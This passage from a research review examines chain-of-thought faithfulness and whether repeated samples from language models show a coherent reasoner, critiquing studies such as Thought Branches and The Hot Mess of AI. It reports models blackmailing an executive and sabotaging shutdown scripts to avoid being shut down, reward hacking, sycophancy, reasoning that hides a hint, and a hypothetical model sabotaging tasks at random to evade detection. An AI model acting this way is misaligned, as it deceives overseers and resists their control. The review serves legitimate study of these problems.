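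Their objection applies even more strongly to agreement between repeated samples. Tests that edit the input at least check whether an explanation fits the model's behaviour when the input changes. Repeated sampling keeps the input fixed, so a model can pass by writing the same unfaithful explanation every time.

Arcuschin and colleagues accept the objection and say their results measure "behavioural faithfulness", which is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness to the internal computation. Failing the tests is therefore informative, even though passing them proves little. They conclude that chains of thought are better suited to discounting unreliable outputs than to certifying good ones.

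Another reply is to set a lower standard for explanations. If a trace correctly indicates how the model would behave when the facts change, it is useful for many purposes, whatever happens inside the network. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) take roughly this approach in *Position*, where they class faithfulness of a chain of thought as one form of self-consistency and propose training models for it. This makes faithfulness measurable, but a trace could meet their definition and still describe a computation the model never ran, as Claude's account of carrying the 1 does.

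### Answering without the trace

One common test checks whether a model's answer depends on its trace. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a version called early answering, which cuts the trace off after each sentence and prompts the model to answer at that point. If the answer stops changing early, the rest of the reasoning is probably post hoc, meaning it came after the conclusion was settled. According to the paper, however, post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and reasoning that isn't post hoc can be unfaithful.

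In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (January 2026), Mehta used a simpler version of this probe to study majority voting. Mehta gave four models 100 GSM8K problems and drew 1, 5 and 20 samples per problem at a temperature of 0.7. For the probe, each model also had to give only the final number, at temperature zero. A trace scored 1, for faithful, if its answer differed from this direct answer, and 0 if it matched.

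The probe gives traces low scores on easy questions. A strong model can probably solve the chair problem without writing anything down. If its direct answer is 27, traces A and B score 0 because they also give 27, even if every line in them describes what the model did. Trace C scores 1 because it gives 57. On any question that the model answers correctly without a trace, the average score is the share of traces that give a wrong answer.

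For a given question, the score also depends only on a trace's final answer, so the probe can't detect whether two traces' steps agree or whether either set of steps is faithful.

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that answers stayed the same with and without a chain of thought mostly on questions where the model already leaned strongly towards one answer. Unfaithful reasoning was more likely on questions where it leaned only weakly. Mehta's probe would tend to give low scores to the questions with a strong leaning, even though the study found more unfaithfulness on those with a weak one.

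### A jump that more samples cannot cause

Mehta's main results are as follows. Accuracy is that of the majority vote, and the probe score is the average over all samples.

| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 samples | Probe score with 1, 5 and 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.0%, 90.0%, 86.0% | 0.540, 0.510, 0.499 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.0%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 0.270, 0.891, 0.661 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98.0%, 99.0%, 98.0% | 0.440, 0.476, 0.541 |
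| Gemini-3-flash | 81.0%, 86.0%, 83.0% | 0.260, 0.212, 0.217 |

Mehta interprets the jump for Claude Opus 4.5, from 0.270 to 0.891, as a sign of overthinking. In Mehta's view, Claude has good first intuitions but second-guesses them when it has to produce several lines of reasoning.

That can't be right if the experiment ran as described. The model writes each sample separately and has no access to the others, so it has no way of knowing whether it is producing the only sample or one of twenty. Let $a_0$ be the direct answer and $a_1, \dots, a_N$ the answers from $N$ traces. The score for a problem and its expected value are

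$$F_N = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(a_i \neq a_0), \qquad \mathbb{E}[F_N] = \Pr(a_1 \neq a_0)$$

The expected value no longer depends on $N$, so drawing more samples makes the estimate less noisy but should not move it up or down. The scores for GPT-5.2 and Gemini indeed changed by less than 0.05.

Chance can't explain the jump for Claude. With 100 problems, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is at most about 0.054, so a rise of 0.621 is more than eleven standard errors. Something other than the number of samples must have changed between the runs.

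The direct answers are the most likely candidate. In the one-sample run, 78% of Claude's traces were correct and 73% matched the direct answer, so at least 51% of the direct answers must have been correct. In the five-sample run, only 10.9% of traces matched. If single traces were about as accurate as the vote, at most about 37% of the direct answers could have been correct. Both runs used the same problems, probe wording and probe temperature, so the share of correct direct answers should have been nearly the same.

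Failed requests could produce this pattern. The study's software sent up to 100 requests at a time and sometimes hit rate limits. If a probe returned nothing and the software treated the empty response as a different answer, the trace would count as faithful. Failures in about 85% of the five-sample probes and 54% of the twenty-sample probes would raise a true score of 0.27 to 0.891 and 0.661, respectively. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the numbers and doesn't require the model to behave differently when other samples exist.

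The data show other signs of trouble. No total from 75 to 100 scored problems can give an accuracy of 74.3%, though 52 of 70 and 55 of 74 do. Yet the breakdown by difficulty implies 74 correct answers out of 100. The margin of error for Claude's one-sample score runs from 0.23 to 0.31, but 100 yes-or-no scores with that average should give a wider range, roughly 0.18 to 0.36.

The accuracies are also suspiciously low. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored 78% from single traces on a test where Lai and colleagues measured 94.6% for the older Qwen2.5-72B. The software searched each response for certain phrases and, if it found none, took the last number as the answer, so it may have misread some correct answers. Such errors would lower accuracy and also raise the probe score, because a misread answer rarely matches the direct answer.

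The study therefore gives no good evidence that voting makes reasoning more or less faithful. A better design would compare traces that support the majority answer with traces that oppose it on the same question, using a measure of faithfulness that doesn't depend on the answer. The raw data might still be worth rechecking, because the direct answers would show whether the probes had failed.

### Reliance on steps outside the stated argument

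*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, November 2026) proposes a measure that uses the model's own token probabilities. A separate language model reads the trace and identifies each step's support, the smallest set of earlier steps from which that step follows. In trace A, the support for "42 − 15 = 27" is the step that leaves 42 chairs after the hall. The measure then tests whether the original model relies on each step's support or on other parts of the trace.

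To do this, it computes the probabilities of the tokens in a step three times: with all earlier steps visible ($p_{\text{all}}$), with only the support visible ($p_{\text{sup}}$), and with no earlier steps visible ($p_{\text{none}}$). The question stays visible throughout. It compares these probabilities using the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Summing over the tokens $t$ of the step gives

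$$D_1 = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{all}} \,\|\, p_{\text{sup}}\right), \qquad D_2 = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{sup}} \,\|\, p_{\text{none}}\right), \qquad \text{unfaithfulness} = \frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}$$

$D_2$ is the influence of the stated support, and $D_1$ is the extra influence of everything else in the trace. If the line about 42 chairs is enough to make the model predict 27, and adding the rest of trace A changes nothing, then unfaithfulness is 0.

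The measure responds only slightly to hidden influences. Liu and colleagues gave a model its own earlier answer, said that an expert considered it correct, and told the model not to mention this. Unfaithfulness at the answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one mathematics benchmark and from 2.9% to 6.2% on a harder one.

It can't detect every kind of unfaithfulness, because it measures only the influence of earlier text. If the model works out 27 directly from the question without using the trace, both $D_1$ and $D_2$ will be close to 0 and their ratio will mean little. For the same reason, it would also miss Claude's two parallel paths for adding 36 and 59.

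Answers with higher unfaithfulness tended to be more uncertain, with a rank correlation of 0.33 to 0.80 across the models and datasets. Part of this correlation may come from how the measure works. If the support alone makes the model almost certain of the right token, the rest of the trace can't change the prediction much, so $D_1$ has to be small. The correlation weakened for steps further from the answer and sometimes reversed.

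Liu and colleagues measure uncertainty as the entropy of the answer's tokens within one trace, given everything the model has already written in it. A model can put nearly all its probability on 27 at the end of trace A and on 57 at the end of trace C, so its samples can disagree even when each answer has almost no entropy. These results would favour the argument that invented reasons vary if they measured disagreement between samples instead. Testing whether unfaithfulness is linked to agreement would require drawing many samples for each question and comparing their average unfaithfulness with how much they disagree.

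Unfaithfulness was not consistently related to correctness. For the largest model tested, wrong answers tended to have slightly lower unfaithfulness than right ones on the two mathematics benchmarks, but higher unfaithfulness on questions that require combining several facts. So even if a method such as regenerating the end of a trace predicts correctness, that doesn't show that it measures faithfulness.

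### Steps that recur and steps that matter

Regeneration can test something closer to faithfulness if it targets one sentence at a time. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, cut a trace just before a sentence $S$ and let the model continue 100 times. They keep the continuations that begin with a sentence of clearly different meaning, $T$, and compare their answers with those from 100 continuations in which $S$ stays in place:

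$$\text{importance}(S) = \mathrm{KL}\left[\,p(\text{answer} \mid T \text{ instead of } S)\;\|\;p(\text{answer} \mid S)\,\right]$$

Suppose that without the sentence, the model answers 27 in 60% of continuations and 57 in the rest. If keeping the sentence raises the share of 27 to 90%, the sentence's importance is 0.31. If it raises the share only to 62%, the importance is about 0.001.

They applied this to 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten mathematics problems. Sentences in which the model made a plan or questioned earlier work influenced the answer more than sentences in which it calculated. Calculations often follow from a plan the model has already chosen, so little is left to decide when it writes them.

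In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four bits to get 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. In the thirteenth sentence, it switches to converting the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, 19, rises sharply. Forcing the model to answer at that point does not reveal this change because it has not yet done the conversion, so probes based on early answers can miss a decisive step.

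A sentence can also seem unimportant because the model writes it again later after it is removed. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample from each point where a similar sentence reappears. They define resilience as the number of rounds it takes before the content stops reappearing. They then measure the change in outcomes using only continuations without that content.

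Resilience and step agreement both concern how readily a claim reappears, but neither measures how much the claim affects the answer. Macar and colleagues give an example in which a model screens job applicants. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" goes with a final No 99% of the time, but it has almost no effect on the answer because the earlier reasoning has already settled the decision.

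A hypothetical example shows how strong this illusion can be. Suppose the model adopts a certain plan early in 80% of samples. With the plan, a particular sentence appears 95% of the time and the model answers No 99% of the time. Without the plan, the sentence appears 5% of the time and the model answers No 20% of the time. The sentence has no effect on the answer. It still appears in 77% of samples, and the model answers No in 98% of the samples that contain it and 34% of those that don't. Someone who saw only the finished traces would probably think the sentence was a main reason for the answer.

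A sentence can also recur and have little effect on the answer because the trace contains a second reason that is enough by itself. Removing either reason doesn't change the answer, although removing both would. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't yet handle such cases well. A low importance score therefore means that the answer doesn't depend on that sentence alone, but the sentence may still describe part of the real process.

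Macar and colleagues' best-known result shows that a prominent stated reason can have little influence. They used a fictional scenario in which a model that is about to be shut down discovers an executive's affair. In traces that led to blackmail, four reasoning models often wrote sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." These sentences were the easiest kind to remove, and stopped reappearing after about one to four rounds of removal. Removing them changed the outcomes by only about 0.001 to 0.003 on the KL scale. For comparison, changing the probability of one of two outcomes from 60% to 64% gives about 0.003. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

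Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival were rationalisations, but they don't rule out a concern for survival elsewhere in the model's internal computation. Both methods also use embedding comparisons to detect whether content has returned. Embeddings often fail to capture negation, so a sentence that rejects a plan could count as a return of the plan.

Their experiments with inserted sentences bear on Parcalabescu and Frank's objection too. Handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings had much larger effects when the model itself produced them at that point. So a model that ignores a mistake inserted by a researcher may be correcting text that doesn't fit rather than ignoring its own reasoning.

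### Reasons that are real but incomplete

Real and invented reasons are not always clearly distinct. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with hints toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each one, a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the opening sentences of each trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue.

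With the hint removed, the model chose the hinted answer more often as Macar and colleagues copied more of the trace, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The written reasoning was therefore helping to produce the answer, but it was still unfaithful because it left out the hint that had shaped it. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning and distinguish it from a justification made up after the decision. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

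Cases where a hint nudges the reasoning weaken both sides of the argument about agreement. Every sample from the hinted prompt receives the same nudge, so the traces can all be biased in the same direction without mentioning the hint. Their steps may agree, as we would expect from the argument against a link, but those steps still contribute to the answer.

Comparing samples across prompts can reveal influences that are missing from the traces. In the job-screening task, Macar and colleagues changed only the applicant's name to suggest a different ethnicity and gender. Such biases are almost never mentioned in a chain of thought, so the samples for a single name would have looked like ordinary assessments of a CV. But the sentences that became more common for one group tended to push the decision in that group's favour, with a correlation of 0.25. On average, differences in which sentences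 appeared accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision.

### Training models to be consistent

If inconsistency across prompts exposes unfaithful reasoning, training could try to remove it. In August 2026, Pres and colleagues argued that developers should optimise language models for self-consistency in general. They don't mean majority voting. Ordinary training judges each response separately, while their method judges responses to related prompts $x_1$ and $x_2$ together. For answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, training maximises the average value of

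$$\phi = \mathbb{1}\left[R(x_1, x_2) \rightarrow S(y_1, y_2)\right] - 1$$

Here $R$ is a relation between the prompts and $S$ is the relation that should then hold between the answers. The score is 0 when the answers follow the rule and −1 when they break it. For example, if two prompts differ only in what the user believes, the answers should have the same meaning.

For a chain of thought, the rule links the stated reasons to the model's behaviour. The trainer finds a factor that the trace presents as decisive, changes it in the prompt, and checks whether the model responds as the trace implies. Trace A subtracts the 15 chairs on loan, so if the school lends 20 instead, the answer should fall from 27 to 22. This is a better target than agreement between samples of one prompt, because a model can't meet it just by repeating a fixed story.

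A model trained for consistency can still be consistently wrong. For example, it could say X is smaller than Y when X is larger, then give the matching wrong answer to the reversed question. Pres and colleagues warn that a model might also avoid contradictions by giving overly cautious answers, and propose training for accuracy and helpfulness at the same time. That should also reduce the risk of the collapse seen when agreement is the only reward. They leave open how much ability a model might lose if the consistency rules make it too rigid.

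Some earlier results are encouraging. According to Arcuschin and colleagues, training against one type of bias carried over to eight others. Another method, which used reversed questions similar to theirs, improved monitoring of models through their reasoning by 35 percentage points.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found that consistency training can strengthen bad behaviour. They tested seven methods on 108 open models deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how it is scored, and emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of harmful examples leads to harmful behaviour in general. But they tended to increase sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. Sycophancy fell in only 12–42% of runs, depending on the method.

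Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes brittle behaviour and reinforces stable behaviour, whether or not the behaviour is good. A habit of agreeing with the user, for example, is easy to apply consistently. They also prove that if higher-scoring responses are more likely to be misaligned, picking the highest-scoring of several responses increases misalignment, and adding candidates never reduces it. But their experiments suggest that much of the improvement in the other behaviours came simply from training models on their own outputs.

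These results don't refute the proposal. Most of the seven methods use a model's own responses as training targets, without the kind of explicit rule that Pres and colleagues want, and none of the four behaviours tested was unfaithful reasoning. But two of the methods do train a model to respond the same way with and without a misleading cue, and they also made sycophancy worse more often than better, so a sensible-looking rule doesn't guarantee a good result.

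Training a model to score better on a measure of faithfulness may also have little effect. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model to rely more on the stated support for each step. On one mathematics benchmark, its unfaithfulness was 19.7%, compared with 19.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 17.3% before any fine-tuning. Combining this with removing irrelevant steps lowered it to 18.3%, which was still above the original 17.3%.

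Even if training for consistency succeeds, it will make consistency harder to interpret. A model trained on reversed questions should pass a test that uses them, whether its reasoning has become more faithful or it has only learned to give consistent answers. The test of the proposal should therefore use something absent from the training, such as an unmentioned hint or a change to the model's internal representations.

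## From variation between samples to claims about a unified reasoner

Researchers also use repeated samples to judge whether a model behaves like one agent with stable aims. According to Sohl-Dickstein (2023), the fear that a superintelligent AI will pursue the wrong goal assumes its behaviour will be extremely coherent. Humans are intelligent, yet their objectives change and their actions often undermine each other. Sohl-Dickstein therefore suggested that very capable AI might also be a "hot mess". Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, tested this idea in *The Hot Mess of AI* by measuring how much of a model's error varies between samples.

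### Splitting error into bias and variance

Suppose a question has four options, of which A is correct. We can write each sample as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. If $y$ is the correct answer in this form, $f$ is a sample and $\bar f$ is the average of all samples, then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\lVert y-f\rVert^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\lVert y-\bar f\rVert^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\lVert \bar f-f\rVert^2}_{\text{variance}}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

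A correct sample has an error of 0, and a wrong one has an error of 2 because it differs from the correct answer in two places. The table compares two models that are each right 40% of the time.

| | Always errs to B | Spreads errors evenly over B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Average of samples (A, B, C, D) | 0.4, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Error | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Bias² | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Variance | 0.48 | 0.72 |
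| Error-incoherence | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The models are equally accurate, but the one with scattered errors scores higher. For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the total error. Their main results use a logarithmic version of the measure, and they report similar trends with squared error.

### Longer reasoning, larger models and averaged answers

Hägele and colleagues drew at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, all available in mid-2025. The tasks included science questions from GPQA, general knowledge questions from MMLU, questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected, and SWE-bench, where a model fixes real software problems and unit tests check the code. For GPQA and MMLU, the 30 samples came from ten prompts with different worked examples, three samples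 each, so part of the measured variance comes from the prompt.

Error-incoherence was higher on questions that took the models longer. Such questions are usually harder, so Hägele and colleagues also split each question's samples at the median length. The longer half had higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy, and on SWE-bench the same was true of runs with more actions. In their revised blog post, the team calls the link with longer tasks their most robust finding.

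This doesn't establish that longer thinking makes errors more varied. Some wrong answers may need a longer argument than others, and a trace may grow longer because the model has already had difficulty with the problem. When Hägele and colleagues raised the models' reasoning budgets, which control how much they can think, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. That fits Althoubi's finding that wrong answers become more alike when a model's reasoning mode is on.

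The effect of model size on error-incoherence depended on question difficulty. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. It also tended to rise on these questions in Gemma 3, but not in Llama 3.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues also cite a survey of 15 people, in which some ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, but this is evidence about people's impressions.

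Averaging several answers, known as ensembling, lowered error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues took 320 samples per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. For groups of $E$ independent samples, theory predicts

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}/E}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}/E}$$

and the variance did fall roughly in this way. If we average ten samples from the model with scattered errors in the first table, its score drops from 0.6 to 0.13. The model's individual traces are as varied as before, so a low score can reflect how someone combines the samples and not how the model reasons.

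### A ratio that can rise as errors fall

Error-incoherence depends heavily on accuracy. If a model is right with probability $p$ and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, its error is $2(1-p)$ and its variance is $2p(1-p)$, so its error-incoherence is $p$. A model that gives the same answer in eight of nine samples therefore scores 0.89 if that answer is right and the ninth is wrong, but 0.11 if that answer is wrong and the ninth is right.

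Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) found in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that the logarithmic version separates these two cases even further, with scores of 1.00 and 0.125. When each sample is a single letter and the most common answer is correct, that version counts nearly all of the error as variance.

The ratio can also rise when a model becomes both more accurate and more stable. Here is an invented example with 100 questions, each with one tempting wrong answer.

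| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it always gets wrong | 50 | 10 |
| Questions it usually gets right | 50, each in 80% of samples | 90, each in 90% of samples |
| Total error | 120 | 38 |
| Total variance | 16 | 16.2 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.13 | 0.43 |

The larger model makes far fewer errors than the smaller one and departs from its usual answer in 9% of samples rather than 10%, but its error-incoherence is three times as high.

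In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM makes a similar objection. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost maximally incoherent by this measure, but RobertM sees no reason to conclude that it couldn't pursue a harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would be much safer than one with mostly constant errors, because any unintended goal would be less likely to persist from one instance to the next. The measure is meant to describe the kind of errors a model makes rather than their number.

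Graham and colleagues reanalysed the results for the hardest fifth of MMLU questions using four other measures, including how often two samples disagree. In each of the three families, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest, and the same was true on GPQA. Graham and colleagues argue that the ratio's dependence on accuracy could by itself produce the reported rise with model size. That dependence can't explain everything, though, because accuracy also improved on the easy questions, where error-incoherence fell. Perhaps the larger models got most of the easy questions right every time, so the few they always got wrong made up most of the remaining error.

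The alternative measures also depend on accuracy, but in the opposite direction. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates that two independent answerers who are each right 95% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of questions. Agreement therefore tends to rise with accuracy even if errors are as scattered as before. Althoubi's collision index avoids this by comparing only wrong samples. It would be 1 for the model whose wrong answers are all B and 1/3 for the one that spreads its wrong answers evenly, however often each was right.

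### Are most failures inconsistent?

Newer results show that the balance differs greatly between tasks and models. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 computer-use tasks. In the standard set-up, 42 tasks succeeded every time, two succeeded four times, and six never succeeded. Scoring each run as a success or a failure gives a total error of 6.4 and a variance of 0.32, so error-incoherence is 0.05. The test was small and used a low reasoning setting, but it shows that a capable model's failures on multi-step tasks can be almost entirely consistent from run to run.

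*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) also found many stable errors. Of 2,014 errors, 60% occurred where the model's answers met a common threshold for high consistency. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), by contrast, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run of an office task and 0.10 in another. A model called Doubao scored 0.10 in all three runs of the same task.

### Can a model with varied results have a stable goal?

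Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it will probably fail inconsistently rather than in pursuit of a stable goal. They compare such failures to industrial accidents. RobertM objects that this conclusion relies on the everyday meaning of "incoherent", while the experiments measure something much narrower. In a reply, the research team agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. The team has since adopted "error-incoherence".

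The objection applies in both directions. A model with one stable goal can still produce varied results if it carries out its plans unreliably or varies its results on purpose. Suppose a model sabotages a task in the same way in 1% of samples, chosen at random to avoid detection, and does the task correctly in the rest. Its error-incoherence is 0.99, although all of its errors serve one plan. Constant errors can also come from a lack of ability, as RobertM points out. For example, a model that always adds the lent chairs in the chair problem isn't trying to miscount them.

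The measure also can't show whether samples share a line of reasoning, because it uses only final results. Hägele and colleagues counted how often the word "Wait" appeared in the Qwen3 traces, but didn't study the structure of the traces further. The word's frequency had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA and a positive one on MMLU.

### What else could explain low variation

A model's samples may hardly vary because one stable process produces them, or simply because the question is easy. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trace unstable benchmark scores to problems on which neither right nor wrong answers clearly dominate. When they drew eight samples per problem from two training collections, the answers were all right or all wrong for more than half of the problems.

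Repeating the question with other models of similar accuracy would help to separate these explanations. If they are all equally stable, the question is probably responsible. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared agents on the same 50 tasks and found that the share of tasks with varying results ranged from 18% for GPT-Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet, so the agent matters as well as the task. The exact figures are uncertain, however, because Sonnet's share was only 25.3% in a separate test on 87 tasks that included these 50.

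A memorised template can also make every sample look the same. To detect one, researchers can change the problem so that the familiar steps give the wrong answer. Suppose the school in the chair problem borrows 15 chairs for its storeroom instead of lending 15. The correct answer is now 57, but a model that follows the old template will subtract and answer 27. If all the samples still give 27, their agreement comes from the template.

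Training may also have narrowed the model's outputs, as rewarding majority answers does. If the model's samples agree more after that training but it does no better on altered versions of the questions, its outputs have probably narrowed without its reasoning improving. Researchers can also test for narrowing by asking for something with many equally good answers, such as a name for a chess club. If forty samples all suggest the same name, reasoning is unlikely to be the cause, because no argument singles out one name.

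### What else could explain high variation

Samples may differ because an early random choice sends them in different directions. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 coding-agent runs and found that those on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. They conclude that small early differences grow into different solution strategies. With one model, DeepSWE-preview, the agent solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five.

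Early divergence is weak evidence for that conclusion, because even a small chance of a mismatch at each token makes long runs differ early, and most of those differences may be only in wording. Prefix regeneration is a better test. If continuations from the same early choice nearly always end the same way, and a different choice leads to a different result, then the early choice explains the variation. If continuations from the same point still end differently, the variation arises later.

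Alternatively, the model may have competing processes, such as two understandings of "lend" that each take over in some samples. Random slips could produce the same mix of answers to a single question. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could put three lending problems in one prompt and check whether errors tend to occur together within a sample. Suppose the model gets each problem wrong 40% of the time. It will get all three wrong in about 6% of samples if the errors are independent, but in 40% if one understanding lasts for the whole sample. *The Hot Mess of AI* acknowledges that it did not study this kind of consistency within a single transcript.

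Such a test needs a control, because a model may copy the approach of its own first answer. Researchers could write the first answer themselves, making it correct in some trials and wrong in others. If later answers follow it as closely as they follow the model's own first answer, copying is enough to explain the pattern. An early choice and competing processes can also occur together, since the first few words may determine which process prevails.

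Traces can also vary because several methods are valid, as in the problem about towers of cubes. In that case the answers should still agree, and each method should keep working when the numbers change. Whether two traces match also depends on the level at which they are compared. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes pairs of runs in which an agent used the same tools in the same order but gave them different inputs, so the runs shared a method but differed in their individual steps.

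Graham and colleagues add two explanations that don't involve faulty reasoning. The question may be ambiguous, or the model may have no preference between the answers. They cite earlier work in which models sometimes sabotaged a script that would shut them down. This behaviour largely disappeared when the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown was more important than finishing the task. In another study they cite, GPT-4o had to choose between options, and when the researchers added a neutral one, it chose that every time. Researchers can therefore test for ambiguity by clarifying the wording, and for a lack of preference by adding a neutral option.

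These explanations may apply to the example Hägele and colleagues use to illustrate incoherence, in which Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about disconnection in almost every sample. They chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the dataset. It doesn't show whether the model had conflicting aims or no settled preference.

### Looking for one reasoner across many answers

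Graham and colleagues designed their own test to rule out ambiguity and indifference as far as possible. They wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or a clearly desirable answer, and drew 20 samples per question. A language model sorted the responses into groups, separating positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at once. The effective number of positions is $e^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the groups' shares of the responses. It equals 1 when every sample takes the same position and 2 when the samples split evenly between two.

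Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question. Versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow data, often to study misbehaviour, were much less consistent. One, trained to write insecure code, averaged about 2.4. When asked to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities in 20 samples, while the original GPT-4.1 always gave the same one. This model had also become worse at arithmetic, but other fine-tuned models that contradicted themselves had not.

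Low variation on these questions still isn't strong evidence of a unified agent. Graham and colleagues note that their idea of a clear answer largely matches what developers train models to say, so the developers' models may be repeating trained responses. Related questions are also needed, as another fine-tuned model shows. It often claimed to be Hitler when asked who it was, and earlier researchers took this as a sign that it had adopted a persona. But it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?". A coherent persona would distinguish itself from the user, so the answers may reflect a strong association with the topic.

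Probability judgments allow a more exact version of this test. A coherent reasoner's estimates should satisfy

$$P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y) + P(X \mid \text{not } Y)\,P(\text{not } Y)$$

*Latent Coherence* (2026) checks whether models' estimates are coherent. For a subset of the questions, it uses three wordings and treats the mismatch for question $i$ under wording $k$ as $r_{ik} = \mu_i + e_{ik}$, where $\mu_i$ is the part that persists across wordings and $e_{ik}$ is noise from the wording. A model with noisy but coherent judgments has mismatches that scatter around zero. If the mismatch stays away from zero under every wording, the judgments themselves conflict.

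Such conflicts can exist even when a model's answers to each question are stable. *Same Place, Different Answer* (2026) asked models for estimates about large areas and the smaller areas within them, and found that the parts often didn't add up to the whole. To test whether noise could explain this, the researchers simulated perfectly coherent models with the same variation between runs. No simulation produced mismatches as large as those in the real models' averaged answers. Averaging more samples would reduce error-incoherence, but it wouldn't make these answers consistent with each other.

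We might also expect a unified reasoner to use similar strategies on different tasks. In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) examined about 9,000 runs of coding agents. They trained a classifier to predict success from 12 features, such as the number of steps and how often errors occurred. For each run, they recorded how much each feature raised or lowered the prediction, then measured how similar these contributions were between runs.

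Agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an average similarity of 0.83 across all runs and 0.81 between repeated attempts at the same task. For the largest Llama agent, the figures were 0.07 and 0.35. Banerjee and Raichura conclude that some agents behave similarly on repeated attempts but have no stable strategy across tasks. However, 0.35 is not a high similarity, and when they compared the features directly, all six systems scored between 0.28 and 0.54. The Llama agents also all ran in the same surrounding software, which may account for some of the difference. Low similarity across tasks isn't necessarily a fault either, because a good reasoner should change its strategy when the task requires it.

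Graham and colleagues' claim is the closest of the four compared below to what the researchers measured, because contradictory samples are direct evidence against a single stable position.

| Work | Claim | What its measure supports |
|---|---|---|
| *The Hot Mess of AI* | Advanced AI will tend to fail inconsistently on hard tasks, without pursuing a stable goal | Variance made up more of the error when the tested models reasoned or acted for longer |
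| Bjarnason and colleagues | Small early differences grow into different strategies | Runs diverge early, and repeated runs often have different results |
| Banerjee and Raichura | Some agents have no stable strategy across tasks | The features that drive a prediction of success vary more between runs for some agents |
| Graham and colleagues | Many narrowly fine-tuned models lack a coherent persona | These models often contradict themselves on questions chosen to be clear |
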